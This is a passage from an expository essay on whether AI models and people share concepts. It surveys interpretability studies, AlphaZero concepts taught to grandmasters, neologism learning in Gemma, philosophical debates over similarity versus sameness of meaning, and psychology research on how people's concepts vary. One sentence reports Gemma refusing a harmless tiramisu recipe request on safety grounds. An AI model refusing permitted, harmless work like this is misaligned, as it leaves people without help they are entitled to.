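Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, based on how researchers search. Probing starts from a human concept, and even when a method doesn't, researchers usually judge the results by whether they can label them coherently. We should therefore expect to find mostly familiar concepts whether or not models contain many unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no aliens, to which one possible answer is that we have been looking in the wrong way.

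They propose starting from the model and looking for a structure that recurs across contexts and changes the output when researchers intervene on it, but for which every available label fits badly or keeps changing. This plan is workable, but a bad label may only show that nobody has found a good one. The "exposure" feature that puzzled Ronge and colleagues also had a poorly fitting label, and it may combine several familiar concepts. Tools that turn activations into sentences would not settle the matter either, since Pierucci and colleagues think that even a complete report from the model might contain no equivalent human concept.

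Chess provides some evidence in both directions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network of a program that learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. So a network can arrive at something close to human concepts without copying them from human data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift towards "alien representations". The lower accuracy suggests that the human concept is harder to find in the deeper layers, but it doesn't show what is there instead,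 or whether a person could learn it, so it doesn't establish that the representations are alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Trying to teach people a machine's concept is the direct way to find out whether they can learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with four of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

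They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. To find such directions, they used the way AlphaZero plans. Before it moves, it explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line, z⁺, with those along a worse line, z⁻, and solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

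The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong at each step of the chosen plan as at the same step of the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights in v, pushes most of the weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The analysis also focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because those were more likely to involve something sophisticated.

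Schut and colleagues discarded most of the resulting directions by testing whether each concept could be taught and then whether it was novel. For the first test, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained the student on some positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

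Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles for each, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
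| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero reached the same square in two moves, first putting the bishop where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn. That pawn move weakened the black king's position, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two afterwards.

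The results are encouraging, but the sample of four grandmasters is very small, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also note that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, though the researchers think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. A comparison group of grandmasters taught with random AlphaZero positions would have helped, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student network. The student trained on one concept also got better at random positions, so at least some of what it learned was more general than the concept.

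It is also unclear how new the concepts were. The novelty filter measures what is missing from human games, and people may have ideas they haven't played. Schut and colleagues say that the bishop puzzle's concept includes strategies players already know from other contexts, and that combining them in these positions was the surprise. The grandmasters may have learned new situations in which to use concepts they already knew. Schut and colleagues would count that as a success too, because their M − H includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

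If the grandmasters did acquire new concepts, then the contents of H changed during the experiment, and we can infer little about whether a concept is alien from its being in M − H today. They also learned without a translation. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what exactly the example puzzles for the bishop concept have in common. The grandmasters' learning seems closer to Kuhn's historian learning "phlogiston" from examples than to someone looking up a foreign word. We can't tell from the scores whether a grandmaster who solves two puzzles out of four shares half of AlphaZero's concept, or has the whole concept and hasn't mastered it yet.

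### New words for machine concepts

Puzzles are a slow way to communicate, and they depend on exceptional students. Ayonrinde has argued in a separate paper that interpretability is a two-way communication problem, in which people learn machine concepts and machines learn human ones. Hewitt and colleagues have a similar view and propose inventing words, or *neologisms*, for concepts that one side has and the other lacks. They would call the sentiment neuron's concept "sentimentₘ", where the m stands for "machine" and is a reminder that the concept probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

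Hewitt and colleagues concede that our existing words may be able to describe any concept, but argue for new words because long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what we meant every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good case for new words, but the concession weakens the claim in their title that we "can't" understand AI with our existing vocabulary. As Sankey pointed out about human languages, a phrase can translate a word, so a machine concept isn't alien if a long description gets it right.

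A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. In their method, *neologism learning*, the researchers add a new word, use it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust its embedding until the model produces the kind of answer they want. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Most of the words trained this way carry a human concept to the machine. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues instead tried to learn a concept from the machine. They had Google's model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word, "goodₘ", on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they later asked for "extremely goodₘ" answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not goodₘ" answers. The gap is small, partly because Gemma tends to give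 everything a 4. When asked for an "extremely not goodₘ" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The researchers learned something about which answers Gemma scores highly, but they could state it in ordinary English.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on a small version of Gemma with seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36%.

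They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, though it had never seen them defined. For the wrong-answer word, it described answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful" content, "like a digital shrug". To check such descriptions, the researchers substituted them for the new words in the prompt and measured the effect again. On average, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap, but the description of a word that made Gemma use "like" more often closed only 32%.

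This is a lenient test of translation, because a description can produce the right behaviour without having the right meaning. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word itself, though most English speakers wouldn't define "wrong" as "incomplete and incoherent". The description can still work because garbled answers are usually wrong.

The researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it works as a word for brevity in both models but not among people. This resembles the case of "billion", where two speakers use the same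 word for different concepts that both of them have, since the models' use of "lack" seems to correspond to the ordinary human concept "short".

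## Whether similarity can replace sameness

Anyone who believes in graded sharing has to explain what makes two concepts similar, and whether similar concepts can serve the purposes for which philosophers used to require identical ones. The philosophers Gilbert Harman (1973) and Ned Block (1986) thought they could, and proposed replacing the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with a scale of similarity, possibly one with several dimensions.

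Philosophers who proposed replacing sameness of meaning with similarity wanted to rescue holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its place in the whole web of a person's beliefs. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, illustrates the problem with holism. Suppose you infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", and your neighbour doesn't. If every inference helps to fix the meanings of the words in it, the two of you mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". So you aren't disagreeing when you accept "rattling snakes are dangerous" and your neighbour rejects it.

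The same thing happens within one person. Block (1998), in *Holism*, imagines someone who accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. For a holist, rejecting the sentence changes which inferences it takes part in, and so changes its meaning, which makes it hard to see how anyone could change their mind. A holist could avoid this by counting only some inferences as part of meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried" but not the one from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment". But many philosophers follow Quine in doubting that anyone can draw this line in a principled way. Harman and Block's proposal doesn't require the line. On their view, the sentence the person rejects is very similar in meaning to the one they accepted, which is enough for a change of mind.

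Block compares this to replacing all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Someone may believe each of 100 statements but disbelieve that all 100 are true, which looks like a contradiction. Degrees of belief resolve this, because someone who is 99% sure of each statement, and treats them as independent, should be only about 37% sure that all 100 are true. But the comparison makes similarity of meaning look a little better developed than it is. Probability theory has rules for calculating with degrees of belief, whereas Block concedes that nobody has yet proposed specific dimensions for comparing meanings or explained how they would fit together.

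### Four jobs for a theory of meaning

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, ask what we would do with a notion of similar meaning if we had one. They think a theory of meaning should do four main things: specify when sentences are true, explain how the meanings of phrases depend on the meanings of words, identify what good translations preserve, and help explain people's behavior. They argue that a notion of similar meaning probably can't do any of these.

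"Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A traditional theory gets this truth condition by pairing "is dead" with the property of being dead. Fodor and Lepore guess that a theory built on similarity would pair it with a range of properties similar to being dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. Unlike expressions with the same meaning, expressions with similar meanings may apply to different things.

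Similarity cannot replace sameness, even if we only require claims to be approximately true. Dogs are a lot like cats, but the claim "dogs are cats" is not even approximately true.

Similarity between extensions is different from overlap, although overlap is the natural way to measure it and researchers who compare features with concepts use measures of this kind. Fodor and Lepore point out that "male college senior" is presumably more similar to "female college senior" than to "rock" or "prime number", though none of these extensions overlap. Male college students also seem more like female college students than like male truck drivers, even though some male students probably drive trucks. If one feature were active only on mentions of male seniors and another only on mentions of female seniors, their overlap score would be zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they had nothing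 in common.

Block has a good answer to the Nixon example. On his *two-factor theory*, a meaning consists of what the word refers to and the role it plays in a person's thinking. Only the role is a matter of similarity. "Is dead" refers to being dead, not to a range of nearby conditions, so the theory gives the right truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore note that the similarity theories they know of either keep the ordinary notion of extension or don't discuss it, so the example of the comatose Nixon mostly counts against a theory that nobody had proposed. But if reference is exact, two people either share it or don't, so only the role can be shared to a degree.

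**Compositionality.** People can understand endless new phrases because a word keeps the same meaning from one phrase to the next. "Brown" means the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat", and contributes that meaning to both. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity of meaning doesn't carry over in this way. They compare the sentences "the leopard is on the mat" and "the explosion caused a lot of damage". "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard", since cats and leopards are both felines, and "leopard" is similar to "explosion", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the explosion sentence is similar in meaning to "cat".

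This example shows that similarity can fail along a chain, but they need one showing that it fails to pass from a word to a phrase containing it. Neither sentence here is part of the other. The chain also switches from one kind of similarity to another halfway along. A better example would replace a single word with a similar one. Changing "dead" to "comatose" in "They buried him because he was dead" turns a description of a funeral into a description of a crime. Similar words often make similar sentences, but small differences can become large when words combine, and a similarity theory would need an account of when that happens.

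Block's 1993 paper answers an earlier argument by Fodor and Lepore about compositionality, that the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" is part of the role of the whole phrase but not of either word. Block replies that a holist can include "dangerous if rattling" in the role of "snake", and then the roles of the words do determine the role of the phrase. This shows that a holist's meanings can be compositional, but it leaves the later objection about similarity open. Words with *similar* roles might still combine into phrases with very different roles, because a function can take similar inputs to very different outputs.

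Translation looks like the job most suited to similarity, because it is plausibly inexact. Fodor and Lepore object that a language has infinitely many sentences, while any theory a translator could write down is finite, so the theory has to pair up basic words, such as "chat" and "cat", and give rules for building translations of sentences from translations of words. These rules preserve similarity of meaning only if similar words make similar sentences. This objection therefore depends entirely on the one about compositionality and is no stronger. Block separately replies that translation depends mainly on reference, so translators can rely on the exact factor and not on the graded one.

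If you want something, and believe it won't happen unless you do a certain thing, you will usually try to do that thing. Fodor and Lepore argue that this rule fails if what you want is merely similar to what your belief is about. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, even though manufacturers make imitations as similar to diamonds as they can. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very like one without, but it matters a great deal which one you think you are in, and much of the purpose of thinking is to tell such cases apart.

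Block replies that psychological laws can generalise over beliefs and desires without mentioning any particular one. The law would be that for any goal *g* and any action *a*, someone who wants *g* and believes that *a* is necessary for *g* will try to do *a*. This law can be true of people even if no two of them ever have exactly the same goal. Block thinks that a law about one specific belief, such as the belief that one is in immediate danger, would be an oddity, like a law of physics about large slippery rocks on mountaintops damaging the cars below.

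The reply works between people, but the law still requires that the *g* a person wants be the same *g* that their belief is about, so sameness is still needed within each mind. That is a problem for anyone who wants to replace sameness everywhere, but graded sharing doesn't require this. Its supporters can say that a person's own thoughts involve exactly the same concept from one moment to the next, while that concept is only similar to anyone else's, or to anything in a network.

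### Similar in which respect

All four objections rest on the general point that, unlike identical things, similar things are alike only in some *respects*, and it can matter which ones. The two landscapes are similar in colour and shape but not in how safe they are.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" because it depends on which properties are compared. Decock and Douven, in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, quote his example of luggage at an airport. A spectator compares the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Two matching black suitcases are therefore very similar to the spectator but not at all similar to a passenger who owns only one of them.

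Decock and Douven don't think this makes similarity useless. They favour a proposal by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, which replaces similarity in general with similarity in separate spaces for colour, shape, time and so on. The context determines which spaces count and how much. This seems right, and it answers the complaint that similarity is hopelessly vague, provided that we can list the respects in which things are compared. We can do that for bags, but nobody has specified the dimensions for meanings, as Block admits, and that is still true. Anyone who reports that a feature is 80% similar to a human concept should at least say whether they are comparing the texts on which it is active, its effects on the output, or something else.

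Similarity may also depend on which item comes first. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. He treated each item as a set of characteristics and defined similarity like this:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ × (shared) − α × (only in *a*) − β × (only in *b*)

Each bracket stands for the combined importance of the characteristics in that group, and θ, α and β are the weights on the groups. If α is larger than β, characteristics peculiar to the first item count for more than those peculiar to the second. Most people can think of more characteristics peculiar to China, so putting China first lowers the score. Similarity, unlike sameness, can therefore depend on the order of the items. A feature active only on mentions of espresso might be quite similar to the concept of coffee, while the concept of coffee is less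 similar to the feature.

### Chains of similar concepts

Suppose we fix the respect in which we compare concepts and declare two of them the same whenever they are similar enough. Decock and Douven describe the standard method: put the items in a space and call two of them similar if the distance between them is within some threshold. For directions in a network, researchers often use the *cosine* of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

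Consider three directions, each of length 1:

a = (0.8, 0.6)  b = (1, 0)  c = (0.8, −0.6)

The cosine of two such directions is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The cosine of *a* and *b* is 0.8, as is the cosine of *b* and *c*, but the cosine of *a* and *c* is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. With a threshold of 0.7, *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, but *a* falls far short of matching *c*.

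This is the worst case, in which *a* and *c* differ from *b* in opposite directions. If they differ from it in unrelated directions, which is easy in a space with thousands of dimensions, their cosine is 0.64, still below the threshold. A stricter threshold only makes the chain longer. If each step has a cosine of 0.99, eleven steps can reduce the cosine between the two ends to about 0.01.

Sameness is *transitive*, meaning that if *a* is the same as *b* and *b* is the same as *c*, then *a* is the same as *c*. Similarity above a threshold isn't transitive, so it can't in general sort concepts into groups whose members all match one another and nothing outside the group. If three networks had the features *a*, *b* and *c*, and *b* matched both *a* and *c* but *a* and *c* didn't match each other, there would be no good answer to how many concepts the networks had between them.

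Someone who believes in graded sharing could drop the threshold and report the three cosines. Similarity can be useful without being transitive, as "lives near" is. But they would then have to either stop saying that two parties have *the* concept of coffee or explain what that means in terms of degrees.

Decock and Douven point out that everyday judgments of identity, like judgments of similarity, can fail to be transitive. Few people think that replacing one plank makes a ship a different ship, but many think so once every plank is new. Decock and Douven suggest that in ordinary use "identical" may mean "highly similar in all relevant respects". If they are right, the failure of transitivity distinguishes similarity from identity in logic, but not from the notion people use when they say that two friends have the same idea.

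### Churchland's state spaces

So far we have assumed that we can measure how similar two concepts are, but Fodor and Lepore deny this too. Their main opponent is the philosopher Paul Churchland, who proposed that concepts are positions or regions in a space and are similar when they are close together. Critics call this view *state-space semantics*. For example, Churchland described a space of faces in which each dimension stands for a characteristic such as nose width. He thought our real space for faces probably had at least twenty dimensions.

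Whether closeness in the space tracks similarity depends on the choice of dimensions. Fodor and Lepore remark that if we replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, closeness would no longer predict which faces look alike. They also ask what makes a dimension stand for one characteristic and not another. It can't be the dimension's position in some further space, because the same question would arise there. Churchland appears to answer that a dimension gets its meaning from what causes activity along it, so a dimension stands for redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore reply that the concept of a dog could then get its meaning from dogs in the same way, which would make the space unnecessary.

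Their most serious objection is about *collateral information*, which is whatever else a person happens to know or believe about a thing. If you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and someone else has never heard of Guadalajara, your space has a dimension that theirs lacks. Churchland defined similarity as closeness within one space, so we can't use his definition to decide whether your concept of Nebraska is similar to theirs. If we count only the dimensions that matter to the concept, we again have to separate meaning from mere belief, which similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

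### Comparing networks by distance

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared the activation spaces of two networks without matching their dimensions. They showed both networks the same stimuli and, within each network, calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of stimuli. Then they correlated the two lists of distances. If the distances between red, purple and green are 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 6, 8 and 10 in the other, the correlation is 1. Scaling or rotating either space doesn't change the correlation, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

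Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of readings of light at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different sense organs, they gave the readings to different networks as decimals, as binary numbers, or as bumps of activity spread over several units. A fourth group of networks received only the sample's serial number, which still carried some information about colour because the samples were in colour order. They trained five networks on each form of input, each with three units in its middle layer, and compared the activations there using the distances between every pair of samples, 196,251 per network.

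Networks with the same form of input had correlations above 0.87, though they had started from different random weights. Correlations across the decimal, binary and bump networks were still above 0.8. The networks trained on serial numbers had somewhat lower correlations with the others. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the middle layer from one unit to ten. Networks with only one or two units in that layer failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same form of input but different numbers of units had an average correlation of 0.934. The average correlation between networks trained on decimals and networks trained on serial numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training.

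They conclude that their measure is "a robust criterion of content similarity" of the sort Fodor and Lepore had demanded. It refutes the idea that nobody can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and researchers still compare distances this way in much larger networks. The networks weren't simply copying their inputs. In the second experiment, the distances in the middle layer of the decimal networks had an average correlation of only 0.232 with the distances between the inputs.

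The evidence about different species is weaker. The decimal and bump inputs were almost perfectly correlated (nearly 1) before any network had processed them, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the serial numbers were very different from the other inputs, and they gave the lowest agreement. All the networks had also learned to sort the same samples into the same five categories, which would push them towards similar arrangements whatever their inputs.

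Fodor and Lepore, replying to Churchland's use of Laakso and Cottrell's work, say that it answers the wrong question. The dimensions in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are units, and a position records how active each unit is, whereas the dimensions in Churchland's theory of meaning are characteristics such as the width of a nose. A method for finding similar brain states in brains of different sizes is useful, but someone would still have to show that similar brain states have similar meanings. Laakso and Cottrell argue that they do because, on Churchland's own theory, the distances between states fix what the states mean. That argument helps only people who already accept the theory. Their method also requires knowing which stimulus produced each state before comparing distances, so it has the same reliance on causes in the world that made Fodor and Lepore wonder what the space was for.

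The measure has more trouble with collateral information. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Churchland's sympathisers can't use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to answer that objection. The design of the experiments supports him, because the objection is about individuals who have learned different things about the same subject, and these networks all learned the same task from the same samples. If the experiment were run again with networks that had learned different things, the correlation would presumably fall. But we couldn't tell from one number for the whole space whether the difference was like knowing how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara or like believing that rocks are alive. Fodor and Lepore use the second kind of example to show that two people can agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are and still have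 very different concepts of a rock.

None of this bears directly on the four objections, because Fodor and Lepore granted for the sake of argument that we could measure similarity and asked what use it would be. The measure comes closest to helping with translation, since we could pair each state in one network with the state in the other that has the most similar distances to everything else. But this would translate only single items, and the translation objection was about sentences.

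### Sameness built from similarity

A compromise is to let similarity decide whether two people have the same concept. Block describes a version by the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose three inferences, A, B and C, are closely tied to the meaning of "if". Lewis would say a word means "if" when most of them hold for it. Someone who accepts only A and B and someone who accepts only B and C then both mean "if", and they can disagree about A and C without talking past each other. This avoids the problem with chains, because we compare each person with a fixed standard rather than with the next person. The risk, Block notes, is that several different meanings are more likely to satisfy a looser standard.

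In *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change*, Brigandt (2004) defends a similar view, which he calls *moderate holism*. On this view, two people share a concept if the inferences they make with a word are similar enough overall. He thinks Block's scale of similarity doesn't help until someone specifies its dimensions, and that what counts as similar enough depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

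Brigandt's example is the gene. Early geneticists, who followed Gregor Mendel, agreed that genes explain patterns of inheritance but disagreed about what genes were. Some thought they were parts of chromosomes, and others thought they were states of the cell or abstract entities. We should ignore these differences and treat the early geneticists as sharing one concept if we want to know what progress molecular biology made, but we need to distinguish several concepts if we want to know why they chose different experiments. A single geneticist's word "gene" can therefore express a broad concept and a narrow one at once. Brigandt compares this with dialects, which linguists pick out from continuous variation in speech without supposing that the boundaries have one correct place.

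This deals well with the objection about action, since we can choose concepts fine enough to explain what each scientist did. It also helps with compositionality and translation. Once we have chosen the boundaries, everyone inside them has the same concept, so combining words cannot make their concepts less similar. It helps less with truth conditions, because Brigandt accepts that a scientific term's reference can change from one use to the next. The chemist Joseph Priestley's word "phlogiston" sometimes referred to nothing, but when he described breathing "dephlogisticated air" he was referring to oxygen. So two people who share a concept, in Brigandt's sense, may still be talking about different things.

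Under moderate holism, the underlying similarities come in degrees, but sharing a concept does not: for any given purpose, two people either share it or don't. Someone just inside the boundary may be more like a person just outside it than like most of the people who count as sharing their concept. A historian can accept this if they can explain why they chose that boundary. It would be less acceptable in a claim about what a network really represents.

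Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, defend sameness outright. They accept that people can communicate without exactly matching concepts, so they set aside one common argument for sameness and argue from logic instead. If one person says that Macron is shorter than Napoleon and another denies it, they contradict each other only if both are thinking about the same Macron. If they are thinking about two very similar men, both can be right. Schroeter and Schroeter also think we need shared concepts to pool what we learn and to debate what something is really like. Their argument supports Fodor and Lepore on truth conditions and extends the point about sameness within one mind to thoughts in different minds.

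Schroeter and Schroeter think people share a concept when their thoughts belong to the same continuous tradition of use, linked through memory and conversation, and we can interpret the whole tradition as being about one thing. Their beliefs don't have to match. Someone could deny that Macron is president of France, or even that he is human, and still be thinking about Macron. "Madagascar" fails the second condition. The name originally referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. The tradition continued without a break, but they count two concepts in it.

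Any exact date for the change would be arbitrary, though, because each use differed very little from the one before. This is the same problem as in the chain of cosines, and Schroeter and Schroeter admit that it makes their own relation of sameness fail to be transitive in borderline cases. They reply that sharp concepts are an idealisation, like the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points and is still useful in most conditions. That defence is reasonable, but it means that exact sharing is less exact than it looked, and anyone who prefers it to graded sharing needs a better reason than transitivity.

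Their account also challenges the usual way of comparing features with concepts. If people share a concept because they belong to a common tradition, then a close match between a feature's activity and people's use of a word isn't enough for the network to share the concept, and a poor match doesn't rule it out. A score for the match would at most measure how well the network understands the topic, as a test measures how well a child understands addition.

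## How far people share concepts with one another

Comparing a feature with "the human concept" of something assumes that people share one concept of it, or at least have similar ones. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people about ordinary words, and found a surprising amount of disagreement.

People sometimes disagree about what a word applies to. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) describes a study of a US survey question that asks people whether they have ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. In follow-up questions, about half the respondents said they had counted only puffs they inhaled, while the other half had counted all puffs. For 54%, a single puff counted as smoking a cigarette, but 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished. Two honest people with the same smoking history could therefore give different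 answers.

### Counting concepts of a penguin

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to estimate how many versions of a concept exist in the population. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one target word, either one of ten animals or one of ten US politicians. Each person saw all 36 pairs of the other nine items and chose which item in each pair was more similar to the target. For example, someone whose target was "finch" had to decide whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair came up twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their choice.

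In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions that used 105 adjectives, such as whether a finch is smart. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. When people were asked the same question twice, they gave the same answer 88% of the time in the first experiment and 86% in the second, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement.

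Marti and colleagues then grouped people with similar answers and treated each group as having its own variant of the concept. Each range in this table spans the values for the different target words.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants found from similarity choices | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Variants found from adjectives | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant (similarity choices) | 14–70% | 13–33% |

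A sample of about 90 people per word will miss rare variants. To allow for this, the researchers used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The formula relies heavily on how many species turned up only once or twice, and it gave roughly 5 to 50 variants per word for the first experiment.

The chance that two people share a variant of a concept depends more on the common variants than on the rare ones. If 80% of people had the same variant, two people picked at random would both have it 64% of the time, however many other variants existed. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, puts the chance for penguins at around 12%. That is slightly below the paper's range for animals and about what eight equally common variants would produce.

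People were mostly unaware of the disagreement. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even people who gave rare answers usually thought they were in the majority. Estimates rose only on questions where more than about 80% of people agreed.

### What the count depends on

Two people's answers to 36 questions can differ on one, ten or thirty, so the raw data are graded. The clustering sorts people into groups, so that each pair counts as either the same or different. It favors having few groups, but also groups whose members answer alike. It assumes that two members of a group will agree on 88% of questions, which is how often people agreed with themselves, and that people in different groups will agree only by chance, on 50%.

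This is easiest to follow with only two people. Before the model sees any answers, it gives even odds that they share a concept. Each agreement multiplies those odds by 0.88/0.50, or 1.76, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.12/0.50, or 0.24. If they disagree on *d* of the 36 questions, the result is:

odds that they share a concept = 1.76³⁶⁻ᵈ × 0.24ᵈ

With ten disagreements, the odds are about 3 to 2 that they share the concept, but with eleven the odds are more than 4 to 1 against it. Assuming that people who share a concept agree on only 75% of questions would have moved the cutoff to between 13 and 14 disagreements.

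With more people, the model compares each person with whole groups, so the result depends on who is in the sample. Marti and colleagues note that adding participants can show that two apparent groups are one wider group. Whether you and I share a concept of a finch could therefore depend on who else took part. This is acceptable when estimating how varied a population is, but it would be strange if sharing a concept were a fact about only the two of us.

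The researchers think their count is probably an underestimate, because more questions would reveal finer differences. The count may also depend on which things people compare. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that words for foods, or for body parts, cluster in similar ways across languages, while the relations between such clusters vary widely. If individuals differ in the same way, comparing animals only with other animals would miss much of the variation.

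None of this shows that people fall into separate groups, because a clustering model produces groups even when people vary continuously, as speakers of neighbouring dialects do. The numbers of variants found for each word in the two experiments had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but this is weak evidence of agreement because two unrelated lists of numbers in these ranges would typically score about 0.9.

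Other methods give very different counts. Duan and Lupyan used a similar task, but described each person by only two numbers: how closely their ratings followed biological categories, and how closely they followed habitats and other associations. A standard clustering method found two groups. People who relied more on categories when judging animals also tended to do so for objects such as trains and vases, with a correlation of 0.33. Some of the variation therefore comes from general habits of judging similarity rather than differences over particular words. Someone who puts seals closer to penguins than to whales may know that seals are mammals but think that living in cold water matters more. Goodman's complaint about similarity applies here too, since nobody told the participants which respect to use.

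*Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures* used yet another method, asking native speakers of English and Chinese how strongly they associated other words with 42 English nouns. It reports more than one concept for nearly 69% of the nouns and only one for the rest, even across two language groups. Marti and colleagues had put the chance of a single shared concept near zero for every word they tested. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but clearly no one can say how many concepts of a penguin there are without first choosing a method.

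These differences may not be differences in concepts. Kidd told Scientific American that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, "presumably because they haven't lifted a penguin". That sounds like a difference in what people believe about penguins, since they can only disagree about it if they are thinking of the same birds. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that the adjectives cause a further problem, because two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have the same idea of seals but different ideas of grace.

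### Concrete and abstract words

In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, Wang and Bi (2021) studied 20 adults and 90 Chinese words, ranging from physical objects to abstract words like "relationship" and "effect". The more abstract the words were, the more people differed from one another, both in how they rated the relations between the words and in the patterns of brain activity that each word produced.

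Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, found the opposite in three sets of brain scans, with 44, 44 and 23 participants and 806 nouns in all. Abstract nouns produced more consistent activity across people in a network of brain regions often linked to word meaning, with correlations between concreteness and consistency ranging from −0.38 to −0.65. The result held after the researchers controlled for word frequency, word length and the age at which people learn each word. Their sample is much larger than Wang and Bi's, but their participants were rating how familiar each word was, which may not bring out the same parts of its meaning. The finding also concerns only brain activity, so it doesn't contradict Wang and Bi's result about ratings.

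A difference between two people's brain activity is hard to interpret unless each person's activity is stable. Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural Representations of Concreteness and Concrete Concepts Are Specific to the Individual*, analysed existing brain scans of people who had each listened to four stories. Activity associated with concrete language was reliable across stories and fairly distinctive of each person, while activity associated with abstract language was variable. A difference between two people's brain activity for an abstract word therefore does not show that each has a settled meaning of their own for it.

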